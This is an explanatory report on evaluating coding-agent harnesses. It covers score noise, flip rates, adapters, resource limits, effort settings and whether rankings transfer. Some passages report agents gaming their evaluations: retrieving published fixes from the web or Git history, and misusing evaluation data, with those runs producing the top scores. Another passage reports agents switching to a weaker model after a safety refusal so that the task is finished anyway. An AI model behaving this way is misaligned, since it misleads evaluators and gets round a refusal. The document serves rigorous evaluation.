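Updates are easier to detect when they change the program on the evaluator's machine. *Skill Roulette*, for example, records each tool's built-in skills at the start of data collection and again after every update. But installing a fixed version doesn't prevent changes on the vendor's servers. Running the same few tasks at the beginning and end of an evaluation can reveal a large change, though not a small one.

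A router is a more direct problem because it chooses a model for each request, often to save money on easy work. Suppose a router sends 70% of tasks to a model that solves 80% of them, and the rest to a cheaper model that solves 60%. The tool's score is 74%. If the vendor then splits the tasks evenly between the two models, the score falls to 70%, even though the evaluator has changed nothing.

*InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by excluding vendors' routers. It tests infrastructure work, such as recovering a failed server or setting up a storage cluster. It defines a configuration as one version of a command-line tool plus one fixed model version, and records both. Each tool keeps its default settings and built-in prompt, which the benchmark treats as part of what it tests.

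One study tested 18 configurations, combining five tools (Claude Code, Cursor CLI, Gemini CLI, OpenCode and Qoder CLI) with models from nine companies. Each configuration attempted 12 tasks three times, for 648 scheduled attempts. Average scores ranged from 45.5% to 89.2%, and changing the model within a single tool could change the score by more than 25 points. Reporting a result only as "Cursor" or "Claude Code" would therefore have told readers little about performance. With only 12 tasks, though, smaller differences between the configurations are unreliable.

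InfraBench's rule is a good default for research because another team can try to repeat the result, although a hosted model can change behind a fixed name, as the HAL team found. The rule also excludes the router, which some customers leave on. A company that plans to use the router should test it as a separate configuration and report the dates of those runs and, if the tool shows it, which model handled each request.

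Tools with no advertised router can also change models during a task. *Coding Agent Index Methodology* describes agents that switch to another model, often a less capable one, when the original refuses a request on safety grounds. The second model then finishes the task, and Artificial Analysis scores the attempt as usual. Evaluators should check the logs for such switches, especially on cybersecurity tasks.

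Some products are hard to automate. A tool that works only inside a code editor needs extra software to operate it, and subscription limits can interrupt a long run. Copilot and Cursor have command-line versions that scripts can run, but these may behave differently from the editor versions. JetBrains found that 39% of Copilot users run it in JetBrains' own editors at least sometimes, so a command-line test doesn't cover everything they use. Evaluators should also check before they begin whether the vendor's terms allow automated testing and publication of the results.

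### The Artificial Analysis Coding Agent Index

Artificial Analysis maintains a large public comparison of coding agents. Each row is one model in one harness at one reasoning setting. Version 2.1 of the index, current since November 2026, averages three benchmarks with equal weight.

| Benchmark | Work tested | Tasks | How each attempt scores | Most that one task can add to the index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
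| FrontierCode-AA 2.0 | Changes to open-source projects | 132 | 0 if it fails an essential check, otherwise 70–100% | 0.25 points |
| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | Technical work in a command-line terminal | 66 | Pass or fail | 0.51 points |
| SWE-Atlas-QnA-AA | Questions about how a codebase works | 124 | Pass only if the answer meets every criterion | 0.27 points |

The last column follows from the equal weights. Terminal-Bench has half as many tasks as FrontierCode, so each of its tasks counts twice as much.

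Every agent attempts each task three times, which makes 966 attempts per row. An attempt that ends in an error, timeout or safety refusal scores zero, although the firm first retries attempts that a provider blocked. It also gives zero to agents that cheat, for example by finding a published solution. Reported time covers only when the agent is running, not setup or grading.

Artificial Analysis reports cost as the average per task at pay-per-token prices. It combines the tokens used in the test with live measurements of how much input each model normally reads from the cache, so an agent isn't penalised for unusually poor caching on the day of the test. The figure can therefore differ from the evaluator's actual bill, and it doesn't show what a subscriber would pay.

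On November 18, Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) gave these results for three leading configurations:

| Configuration | Effort setting | Index score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon in Antigravity CLI | Extra high | 59 | $6.86 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code | Maximum | 58 | $12.61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 in Claude Code | Extra high | 58 | $15.47 |

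The one-point lead means little. If repeated attempts at the same task vary with a standard deviation of 30 points, the difference between two index scores has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points from chance alone. The cost difference is much more useful to a buyer. All three configurations are native pairings, so these figures compare products rather than models. The effort settings are also higher than many users' defaults, so the table is better evidence of strong performance than of typical use.

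These rows would be expensive for another evaluator to reproduce. If the three benchmarks cost about the same per task, 966 attempts would cost roughly $6,600 with Gemini 4 Neon and $15,000 with Fable 5.2.

Artificial Analysis compares harnesses separately by running two models, the open-weight GLM-5.3-Flash and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, in several harnesses at maximum effort. It hosts GLM itself, which removes most differences between providers. Devin CLI, however, runs both models on Cognition's servers, so its results could also reflect the hosting.

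Each harness uses its default settings unless its developer or GLM's maker, Z.ai, has published settings for GLM. GPT-6 Luna runs with the same settings, apart from changes needed to connect to OpenAI. This keeps the harness constant across the two models, but settings chosen for GLM may not suit Luna. Neither model is among the strongest available, and in Ramp's tests Luna depended on its maker's harness far more than Fable 5.2 did. The comparison may therefore exaggerate how much a harness matters for the best models. In August, Artificial Analysis had instead compared Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, Cursor CLI and OpenCode, according to *编程智能体基准测试*, the Chinese edition of its benchmark page.

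The index has gone through eight versions since May 2026, so a score is meaningful only with its version number. The November article doesn't give a version number. Replacing a benchmark can change how models rank as well as their scores. In Cognition's own tests, Claude Opus 5.5 led Grok 4.7 by 7.0 points on FrontierCode 1.1 and by 16.9 points on version 2.0. SWE-2 fell from third to last among the six models Cognition compared.

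### Popularity or capability

For a claim about typical use, popularity is a good reason to include a tool. What matters is popularity among the users the claim is about, so a study of large companies should probably include Copilot even if Claude Code leads worldwide. Adding up adoption figures overstates how many developers a set of tools covers, because many people use several. The figures also go out of date quickly. An evaluator who picked the top three tools in January would have included Cursor and left out Codex, which overtook Cursor by the summer.

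Usage figures can also serve as weights for averaging results, but the average then depends on the survey. Suppose a new search tool adds 6 points in Claude Code and nothing in Copilot. Weighting the two by JetBrains' summer figures gives an average gain of 3.9 points, while Stack Overflow's figures give 2.6. Evaluators should report the result for each coding tool separately so that readers can apply weights that match their own users.

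Popularity is weaker evidence of capability. The research institute imec chose Claude Code, Codex and Pi for a comparison because they were popular, which is a sensible way to make a shortlist. But a tool may be popular because of its price, existing contracts or a familiar editor. Runta ran Kimi K3 30 times in each of 12 harness configurations. Codex solved 20 tasks, Claude Code 19, Kimi's own harness 17 and OpenCode 15. Of these four, the two most popular solved the most tasks, but a difference of five tasks could easily be due to chance.

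An evaluator who wants to measure a model's maximum performance should also test it in third-party developer tools, even if few people use them. Tunguz describes tests by the security company Endor Labs in which GPT-5.5 produced working code on 87.2% of tasks in Cursor and 61.5% in Codex. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 91.1% in Cursor and 87.2% in Claude Code. The gap for GPT-5.5 is much larger than in most comparisons between makers' own harnesses and third-party ones, so it could partly reflect a setup problem in Codex. Still, testing only in the makers' own harnesses would have given a lower maximum for both models.

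## Separating a harness effect from noise and from a poor setup

GPT-5.5 scored 26 points higher in Cursor than in Codex. The gap could come from the harnesses themselves, from luck, or from a fault in how the testers connected one of the harnesses, and one run of each configuration can't separate these explanations. To rule out luck, an evaluator has to rerun the same configuration and see how much the score changes. A rerun won't expose a faulty setup, because the fault lowers the score every time, so the evaluator also has to inspect the setup.

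### How much a score changes by itself

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested three open-weight models in two harnesses at two temperature settings, and ran each of the twelve configurations ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. A single configuration's highest and lowest scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The standard deviation was typically 1.5 points, and setting the temperature to 0 did not reduce it.

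Two runs of the same task usually diverge within the first 1% of the text, and the difference then grows. On one task, two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 produced the same first 93 tokens, then worded the next step differently. One run searched a single file, put its new code in the wrong place and failed. The other searched a whole directory, found the right place and passed.

Many published harness comparisons are based on one run per configuration, including Harness-Bench and the comparison in which Vats and Golev reported differences of up to 8 points.

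### Flip rates and paired comparisons

A rerun can leave the score unchanged even though many individual outcomes differ, because tasks that go from pass to fail cancel those that go the other way. The flip rate counts every change. For two runs on the same n tasks, let b be the number of tasks that only the first run passed and c the number that only the second passed. Then:

flip rate = (b + c) / n

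difference in pass rate = (b − c) / n

The table applies this to Liu and Han's results for Claude Opus 5.5 on 391 software-repair tasks, with one run in each harness.

| Comparison | Only the first passed | Only the second passed | Flip rate | Difference (points) | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent | 11 | 3 | 3.6% | +2.0 | 5.7% |
| Claude Code and OpenCode | 10 | 3 | 3.3% | +1.8 | 9.2% |
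| mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode | 4 | 5 | 2.3% | −0.3 | 100% |

The last column comes from McNemar's exact test, which treats each flipped task as a fair coin toss. Fourteen tosses split 11 to 3, or more unevenly, 5.7% of the time. Three comparisons give three chances to find a difference by luck, and correcting for this raises the 5.7% to 17%. Claude Code's 2-point lead may be real, but these runs don't establish it.

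Comparing the harnesses task by task is much more precise than comparing their overall scores. Treating the first two scores as independent samples would give their difference a standard error of about 1.7 points, while pairing the results by task gives about 0.95 points. Reaching that precision without pairing would take three times as many tasks.

A rerun shows how many flips to expect when the harness stays the same. If the flip rate between reruns is f and flips are equally likely in both directions, the difference between two runs' scores has a standard deviation of about √(f/n). With 45 tasks and a flip rate of 13%, that is 5.4 points, so two equally good harnesses would differ by at least 5 points about a third of the time. In the reliability formula, this noise is part of σ²_res.

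### Seven models in three harnesses

Liu and Han compared harness differences with the variation between reruns in a large study. They ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode on SWE-bench Verified, without web access. They removed eight tasks that need a public web service and split the rest into a hard set of 45 tasks, which the benchmark's annotators rated as taking a person more than an hour, and a larger set of the other 447. All seven models attempted the hard set, and four also attempted the larger one. Dickson's article describes the study's first version, which had only five models in all three harnesses.

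The table shows how many of the 45 hard tasks each configuration passed. Entries with several numbers list separate runs.

| Model | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 11 and 10 | 15 and 13 | 11 and 11 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 19 (of 43) and 20 | 17 and 18 | 17 and 14 (of 44) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 21 and 23 | 22 | 19 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 22 and 19 | 20 and 18 | 18 and 18 |
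| HY4-Preview | 23 and 24 | 26 and 24 | 21 and 24 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 24 and 23 | 21 and 20 | 27 and 27 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36, 37 and 36 | 37 | 38 |

No harness was best for every model. With HY4-Preview, mini-SWE-agent beat OpenCode by five tasks, or 11 points, in the first run, but in the second run each of the three harnesses passed 24 tasks.

Rerunning a configuration and swapping its harness each changed the outcomes of a median 13% of the hard tasks, while swapping the model changed a median 26%. On the larger set, where DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash ran twice in every harness, reruns changed the outcomes of 6–8% of tasks and harness swaps changed 7–8%.

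One harness can be better than another even if switching between them flips as many outcomes as rerunning one of them. A rerun on 100 tasks might flip four outcomes to pass and four to fail, leaving the score unchanged. Switching harnesses might also flip eight outcomes, but with five gains and three losses, the score would rise by 2 points.

Liu and Han therefore checked whether a harness kept winning the same tasks. With the two Qwen models, they found 12 cases where a pair of harnesses disagreed on a hard task in both runs. The same harness won both times in five of them. When they compared the two models in the same harness, the same model won both times in 10 of 15 cases. The counts are small, but they suggest that most of the disagreements between harnesses were luck.

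By contrast, Hardy and colleagues found in HAL data that harnesses probably differ in which tasks they help with. The two results may be compatible, because HAL often compared a harness built for one benchmark with a general-purpose one, while Liu and Han compared three general coding harnesses.

The larger set gives tighter estimates. The table shows differences in points, with 90% intervals in brackets. A positive number means the first harness did better.

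| Model | Claude Code − mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code − OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent − OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | −1.8 (−4.7 to +1.1) | +2.9 (−0.3 to +6.1) | +4.7 (+1.6 to +7.8) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −1.4 (−3.7 to +1.0) | +7.9 (+4.8 to +10.9) | +9.2 (+6.1 to +12.3) |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | +1.6 (0.0 to +3.2) | −0.2 (−1.8 to +1.4) | −1.8 (−3.2 to −0.4) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +2.0 (+0.4 to +3.9) | +1.8 (+0.2 to +3.5) | −0.3 (−1.7 to +1.2) |

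In eight of the twelve comparisons, the whole interval lies within 5 points of zero. This is stronger evidence that the difference is small than a non-significant result, which can mean only that the test was too small. The other four comparisons involve OpenCode with a Qwen model. Liu and Han first planned on a 10-point limit and chose 5 after these runs, so the intervals are more informative than the count of eight.

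A statistically significant difference in one run can be absent from another. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode differed by 0.2 points in the first run on the larger set. In the second run, OpenCode led by 3.4 points, which was significant even after correction for three comparisons. Over both runs, the lead was 1.8 points and not significant.

Liu and Han also ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash twice in each harness on two other kinds of work. On 400 spreadsheet tasks, the intervals excluded any difference between harnesses above 2 points. On 150 data-analysis questions, Claude Code had the highest score in the first run and the lowest in the second. These tests cover only one model, so they are a limited check on whether the coding results apply to other kinds of work.

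### The smallest gap a test can find

On the hard set, two runs typically disagree on about six tasks. If all six favour one harness, the result is just significant, since chance alone would produce it 3% of the time. Five out of five would not be significant, since chance would produce that 6% of the time. Liu and Han calculate that a true gap of about 13 points would give a significant result only half the time. At this rate of disagreement, a single run on 45 tasks has less than an 80% chance of detecting a gap of any size. With 445 tasks, it has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 5 points.

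For a few hundred tasks or more, an approximation is good enough for planning:

smallest gap found four times in five ≈ 2.8 × √(f / (n × r))

Here r is the number of runs per configuration. The formula assumes nearly all flips come from rerun noise, and its result can be too low by as much as one point. The table uses a flip rate of 14%, about the rate Liu and Han found for harness swaps in their first round of runs.

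| Tasks | Runs per configuration | Smallest gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 10.5 |
| 100 | 3 | 6.0 |
| 300 | 1 | 6.0 |
| 300 | 3 | 3.5 |
| 445 | 1 | 5.0 |
| 445 | 3 | 2.9 |

Extra runs reduce rerun noise as much as extra tasks do, but only extra tasks make the result more representative of other work. Bjarnason and colleagues found a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which corresponds to a flip rate of about 22%. They estimate that detecting a 2-point gap on 500 tasks takes nine runs per configuration, and detecting a 1-point gap takes 36. Flip rates vary between models, so evaluators should measure the flip rate in a pilot and use it in the formula.

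Someone who cares about one particular task needs even more runs. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) asked agents to improve a program that predicts flight delays. They tested two models in three harnesses, ran each configuration 52 times, and scored each finished program by the chance that it ranks a late flight above an on-time one. The standard deviation of the scores within a configuration was typically 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst configurations' averages. With three runs per configuration, the weaker configuration came out ahead in 28–44% of comparisons. Separating the harnesses reliably would have taken roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.

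### Where the harness did matter

Two of the harness differences in Liu and Han's results are too large to dismiss as rerun noise. With Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set, OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points, but with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard set, it led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points over two runs (90% interval 7 to 23). On the larger set, the same two harnesses differed by less than 2 points with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The 14-point lead is also the largest difference among 21 comparisons on the hard set, so luck probably inflates it.

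OpenCode's deficit with Qwen3.8-27B seems to come partly from a 32,000-token limit on a single response. OpenCode ended 34 attempts when the model reached that limit, and 33 of them failed. Claude Code had responses cut off in 52 attempts, but it prompted the model to continue and lost only one attempt this way. OpenCode's deficit roughly halves when we exclude tasks on which either harness reached a limit or lost the attempt to a fault.

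Liu and Han then raised OpenCode's limit to 131,000 tokens on 73 affected tasks. Passes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts, but the increase was not statistically significant. On 41 tasks that OpenCode had failed, they also tested the prompt that Claude Code uses to tell a model to continue. OpenCode passed 63% of attempts with the prompt, but it also passed 59% without it, because whether a response gets cut off varies from run to run. Anyone who had rerun the failed tasks only with the prompt would have credited it with nearly all of that recovery.

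A company that will use OpenCode with that limit should count the lost attempts, while an evaluator who wants to know how well OpenCode can work with Qwen should raise the limit and test again.

The harness's effect on cost also depended on the model. With GLM-5.3-Flash on the hard set, the most expensive harness (Claude Code) cost 3.2 times as much per attempt as the cheapest (OpenCode) in the first run and 4.0 times as much in the second. Claude Code passed 41 of 90 attempts and OpenCode passed 36, a difference too small to distinguish from noise. The corresponding cost gap was 8% with Claude Opus 5.5 on the hard set and 3% with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set.

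A harness that sends little text per call can still use many tokens per task. Mini-SWE-agent has by far the shortest initial prompt of the three harnesses, but with DeepSeek-V4-Flash it made 141 model calls per task, compared with 104 in Claude Code, and used the most tokens.

### An adapter that cost 52 points

Every harness needs an adapter, the code that passes it a benchmark's tasks and collects its answers. A weak adapter can give a good agent a low score. Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Claw-SWE-Bench*, ran the model GLM 5.1 in OpenClaw on 350 software-repair tasks, three times with each of two adapters.

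With the minimal adapter, the model had to write its changes as a patch, a text format that specifies exactly which lines to replace. A wrong line number or a missing line break can make a patch unusable. The full adapter let the model edit the files directly and then used Git, the standard version-control program, to produce the patch.

The success rate was 19.3% with the minimal adapter and 71.2% with the full one. Liu and Han quote 19.1% and 73.4%, which come from an earlier version of the paper. With the minimal adapter, 69.1% of the patches could not be applied. About 62% of the rest solved the task, so the patch format accounts for most of the gap.

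If evaluators had run OpenClaw through the minimal adapter and another harness through a good one, the scores would have differed by dozens of points, and reruns would have reproduced the gap. Evaluators can catch this kind of setup fault by counting unusable submissions separately from wrong answers.

### Unequal limits on time and tokens

With Qwen3.8-27B on the hard set, Liu and Han gave OpenCode 5,760 seconds per task and Claude Code 36,000. When they reran OpenCode with the longer limit, its timeouts fell from 12 to none, but its passes rose only from 31 to 32 of 89 attempts. The large difference in time limits had little effect on OpenCode's passes, which they could learn only by testing it.

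Giving every harness the same tight limit also favours those that use less. On the larger set, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash passed 82.7–82.9% of tasks in all three harnesses in the first run. When Liu and Han rescored those attempts as if each had a budget of about 7,900 output tokens, the score fell to 53.5% in Claude Code, 49.2% in OpenCode and 33.7% in mini-SWE-agent. A limit can therefore create a ranking, although an agent that knew about the budget might have worked differently. Unless the claim is partly about economy, the limit should be high enough that few attempts reach it.

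### Effort settings and translated requests

Setting two models to "high" effort doesn't make them equivalent. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes several mechanisms behind the same labels. OpenAI trained its gpt-oss models to follow an effort word in the system prompt. Qwen3 enforces a token budget by interrupting the model's reasoning. Moonshot trained Kimi K3 with penalties for exceeding a budget.

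Higher effort doesn't always raise the score. In Sun and colleagues' tests on Terminal-Bench, moving GPT-5.6 Sol from high to extra high effort gained five tasks and lost eight. On ten legal tasks, *Parthenon Law* (2026) found that moving from medium to high effort helped GPT-5.5 in Codex but hurt Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code. Both differences could be noise, but they are a reason not to assume that a comparison is fair because the effort labels match.

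A setting may also have no effect. *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 a reasoning budget of 4,000 or 32,000 tokens per request. Sessions under the two budgets were indistinguishable because the model typically used about 400 tokens per turn. The study left Claude Code's effort level to each machine's settings. Most logs that recorded a level showed extra high, but some Opus 5 sessions ran at high and most local sessions with Claude Fable 5.1 ran at medium.

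Defaults can also differ between models in the same harness. According to Anthropic, in late April 2026 Claude Code defaulted to extra-high effort for Opus 4.7 and high effort for every other model. Evaluators should set the effort explicitly and compare the reasoning tokens in the logs to see whether the setting worked.

The translation layer that connects a harness to another company's model can also drop or change settings. Liu and Han found that Claude Code sent an effort setting to their locally served Qwen models, but the server ignored it. They couldn't remove the translation for those models, so they ran Claude Opus 5.5 through Anthropic's own interface in all three harnesses to see whether Claude Code did much better without translation. Claude Code led by about 2 points on the larger set and had no lead on the hard one. This result makes a large translation penalty less likely but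 can't rule one out for a particular model.

Translation can affect cost without affecting answers. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka describe a study by Lawrence in which twelve harness configurations used one model through the same gateway. Claude Code, the only one to use the gateway's Anthropic-style format, read almost none of its input from the cache, while the others read 56–85% of theirs. In Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's own data, one job cost $0.08 in Pi and $1.86 in Claude Code with the same model, a difference due mostly to caching. A buyer who connects the harness differently may pay a very different amount.

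### Solutions the agent can look up

Benchmarks such as SWE-bench use real software problems whose fixes are often public. In Liu and Han's early runs with web access, DeepSeek and Qwen models retrieved the original fix in 312 of 439 attempts, and Claude models in 4 of 445. Of the DeepSeek and Qwen attempts that found the fix, 96% passed, compared with 71% of those that never used the network. Liu and Han discarded all the web-enabled results and blocked web access at the network level.

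Even with the web blocked, an agent can find the answer if it is already on the machine. Zheng and colleagues found that many of their task containers included the project's later Git history, including the fix. They removed this history and retested eight models in OpenClaw. No model scored higher, and Claude Opus 4.7's score fell by 8.0 points.

Leaks distort comparisons because some configurations exploit them more than others. On SWE-bench Pro, Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol read the commit containing the fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra-high effort. When they removed the commit history and restricted web access, its success rate at extra-high effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. With the leak in place, an evaluator could have mistaken a configuration that was better at finding the fix for one that was better at programming.

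Cutting off the network can create a new fault. OpenCode downloads its file-search program on first use, so its search tools fail offline. Liu and Han installed the program in advance. Without it, OpenCode scored 11 points lower with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on the hard set, although a gap that size on 45 tasks could be due to chance.

### Anthropic's test of machine resources

An agent that installs software and runs tests needs memory and processing power, so the machine can affect the score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* tests this on Terminal-Bench 2.0. It uses one Claude model in one harness and changes only the resources available to each container, the isolated environment where a task runs.

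Terminal-Bench recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. A container system can treat these amounts as a guaranteed minimum, a maximum, or both. If they are both, a brief rise in memory use can end the attempt. Anthropic tested six settings, from this strict one to no maximum. The table shows the three for which it published error rates.

| Maximum resources | Attempts lost to infrastructure errors | Change in success rate |
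|---|---|---|
| The recommended amount | 5.8% | Baseline |
| Three times the recommended amount | 2.1% | Within noise |
| No maximum | 0.5% | About +6 points |

Up to three times the recommended amount, the extra resources mainly prevented crashes. Most of the attempts they saved from crashing failed anyway, so the success rate hardly changed. Beyond that, success rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6, because the extra resources let the agent use methods it couldn't use before. On one statistics task, for example, some models begin by installing a large set of data-science packages. Under a tight memory limit, the container runs out of memory before they write any code. Other models write the calculation themselves and need much less memory.

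The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised scores by 1.54 points. Anthropic also noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, perhaps because of traffic on its servers, but did not measure this. It advises readers to be sceptical of leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the setups are documented and match.

Anthropic used only one harness in this test, so the results don't show whether tight limits hurt some harnesses more than others. Tight limits could have uneven effects, since a harness that starts more processes or runs more tests would reach a limit sooner. Anthropic recommends setting the guaranteed amount and the maximum separately, and considers three times the recommended amount a reasonable maximum for Terminal-Bench 2.0.

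### Checks before counting a result

An evaluator can run most of these checks on a few tasks before paying for the full evaluation.

1. Submit a known correct solution and an empty one through each adapter. The first should pass and the second should fail.
2. Run about ten tasks in every configuration and check the logs for tool errors, cut-off responses and early stops. For the same model at the same effort, compare the reasoning tokens per call across harnesses.
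3. Block network access except to the model and any services the tasks need. Remove later Git history, install anything the harness normally downloads, and search the logs for attempts to find published solutions.
4. Fix the harness version, model version and effort setting. For a hosted open-weight model, fix the host too, as Arjmandi did.
5. Use the same resource limits everywhere, and run every configuration on every machine. Mix the order of the runs so that a slow server or a busy hour doesn't affect only one harness.
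6. Decide in advance how to count each way an attempt can end. Arjmandi recorded completed attempts, time limits, agent errors and infrastructure failures separately. Liu and Han counted attempts that reached a limit but excluded those lost to infrastructure. If one harness has far more infrastructure failures than the others, find out why before excluding them, because the harness may be causing them.
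7. Read the highest-scoring attempts for broken rules. In Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's main experiment, 10 of 312 runs misused the evaluation data, and those ten included the seven highest scores.
8. Rerun each configuration at least once with nothing changed. Report the flip rate between reruns beside the flip rate between harnesses, and give the paired difference with its interval. If the interval includes gaps large enough to change the conclusion, add runs or tasks, or report that the test couldn't settle the question.

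## Whether model rankings hold across configurations

An evaluator who has ruled out noise and setup faults knows how the models compare in the harnesses tested. Many readers will use other harnesses or have other kinds of work, and they may want to reuse the scores, the ranking, or the choice of harness. A score transfers if a model that solves 60% of tasks in one harness solves about 60% in another. A ranking transfers if the same model wins in both, even if every score changes. A choice of harness transfers if the harness that suits a model on one set of tasks also suits it on another set, or suits the next model.

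A model's score can carry over from one harness to another even when its rank does not. *PolyWorkBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in four harnesses on 67 workplace tasks that mix languages, such as turning Japanese receipts into an English spreadsheet. The table shows scores out of 100 for four of the models, and their ranks among all eight.

| Model | Claude Code | OpenClaw | Hermes | Codex |
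|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92.3 (1st) | 77.8 (5th) | 80.5 (3rd) | 69.8 (6th) |
| GLM-5.2 | 85.5 (2nd) | 85.3 (1st) | 82.3 (2nd) | 88.7 (1st) |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.5 (3rd) | 79.4 (2nd) | 83.7 (1st) | 80.8 (2nd) |
| GLM-5.1 | 78.5 (8th) | 78.3 (3rd) | 79.0 (5th) | 78.1 (4th) |

GLM-5.1's score changed by only 0.9 points, but its rank went from last to third because the other models' scores changed. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest score in Claude Code but came sixth in Codex. GLM-5.2 never ranked below second, so it would be the safest choice for someone who didn't know which harness they would use.

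Each of these scores is the best of up to three runs, which favours configurations whose results vary a lot. When Li, Liu and colleagues instead took the best of three attempts at each task, the gap between Opus 4.8's best and worst harness shrank from 22.5 to 14.1 points, so some of the original gap came from inconsistent runs. Some figures in the paper's text also disagree with its main table.

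In most studies, scores vary more across harnesses than GLM-5.1's did. *OfficePrism* (2026) tested ten models in five harnesses on 420 Chinese-language office tasks, running each configuration once. When the model and the way tools were presented stayed the same, the best and worst harnesses differed by a median of 8.6 points. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved between 8 and 11 of 15 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, depending on the harness. It beat Claude Haiku 4.5 in all four harnesses, but usually by a single task.

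### Sixty-six results on three benchmarks

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, tested all three kinds of transfer. They ran five models in OpenHands, Pi, DeepSeek's own harness (DSH) and openJiuwen, an open-source agent framework. They also ran Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code and GPT-6 Astra in Codex. That makes 22 pairings, which they count as 66 configurations because they ran each on three benchmarks:

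- TUA-Bench, with 120 general computer tasks done through a terminal
- ALE-CLI, with 99 tasks from professional work
- Terminal-Bench 4, from which they used 63 hard command-line tasks

The first two give partial credit. Terminal-Bench is pass or fail, and the table shows how many of its 63 tasks each pairing solved.

| Model | OpenHands | DSH | Pi | openJiuwen | Claude Code or Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
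| Claude Opus 5 | 36 | 22 | 19 | 26 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 31 | 33 | 38 | 34 | 35 |
| GLM-5.3 | 26 | 27 | 20 | 26 | Not run |
| Kimi K3 | 7 | 11 | 7 | 18 | Not run |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 | Not run |

Claude led GPT by 7.94 points in OpenHands but trailed it by 30.16 points in Pi, 17.46 in DSH and 12.70 in openJiuwen.

Claude's five-task lead in OpenHands is too small to be statistically significant. GPT's 19-task lead in Pi is significant regardless of how many solved tasks the two models had in common. The gap changed by 24 tasks between the two harnesses, several times what rerun noise would normally produce. The results are strong evidence that the harness changed the size of the gap, but weaker evidence that Claude is the better model in OpenHands.

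Kimi came fourth and DeepSeek fifth in all four shared harnesses. Of the ten pairs of models, eight kept the same order in all four, and both exceptions involved Claude. The models' scores were closer together on the other two benchmarks, where only four pairs kept their order on TUA-Bench and five on ALE-CLI.

The next table shows each model's best harness on each benchmark, with its lead over the second best in points.

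| Model | TUA-Bench | ALE-CLI | Terminal-Bench 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code (3.5) | Claude Code (1.1) | OpenHands (7.9) |
| GPT-6 Astra | openJiuwen (1.0) | Pi (1.8) | Pi (4.8) |
| GLM-5.3 | openJiuwen (0.2) | OpenHands (3.4) | DSH (1.6) |
| Kimi K3 | openJiuwen (5.6) | openJiuwen (6.9) | openJiuwen (11.1) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | openJiuwen (5.0) | OpenHands (0.4) | DSH (1.6) |

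The best harness changed across benchmarks for four of the five models, but many of the leads are tiny. A 1.6-point lead on Terminal-Bench is a difference of one task. A harness chosen on such a narrow lead can do much worse on other benchmarks. DeepSeek's best harness on Terminal-Bench, DSH, was its worst on the other two, where it scored more than 10 points below the best.

The evidence that Kimi performs best with openJiuwen is stronger. On Terminal-Bench, openJiuwen did better than the runner-up on eight tasks and worse on one. It still led by 3.1 to 6.4 points after Li, Zhou and colleagues removed the three tasks on each benchmark that favoured it most. On ALE-CLI, however, its advantage depended on the kind of work. It beat Pi by 24.8 points on life-science tasks but trailed it by 2.3 points on computing and mathematics.

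The native pairings gave mixed results. Claude Code was Claude's best harness on two benchmarks and second best on the third, while Codex was never GPT's best. But the best score among four other harnesses is probably partly luck, so their average is a fairer comparison. Claude Code beat that average by 5 to 8 points on every benchmark, and Codex was within 2 points of it. DeepSeek in DSH, also a native pairing, did badly on two of the three benchmarks.

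Which model was cheaper also depended on the harness. In Pi, GPT cost $4.66 per Terminal-Bench task and Claude $20.28. In DSH, GPT cost $19.94 and Claude about $17.80.

### Why a model did well in one harness and badly in another

To find the causes, Li, Zhou and colleagues compared logs of the same model attempting the same Terminal-Bench task in OpenHands and Pi. In ten pairs of logs, they found 192 signs of failure that the model could act on, and the model responded to 180 of them without being told to. The outcome usually depended on whether the harness reported the failure to the model. The logs from all three benchmarks showed three common ways for a harness to end or stall a run that the model might have rescued.

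Pi's shell has no default time limit. In 34 Pi runs on TUA-Bench and Terminal-Bench, the last command hung and the model received nothing more. GPT set its own time limits on more than half of its shell commands in Pi, which partly protected it from these hangs.

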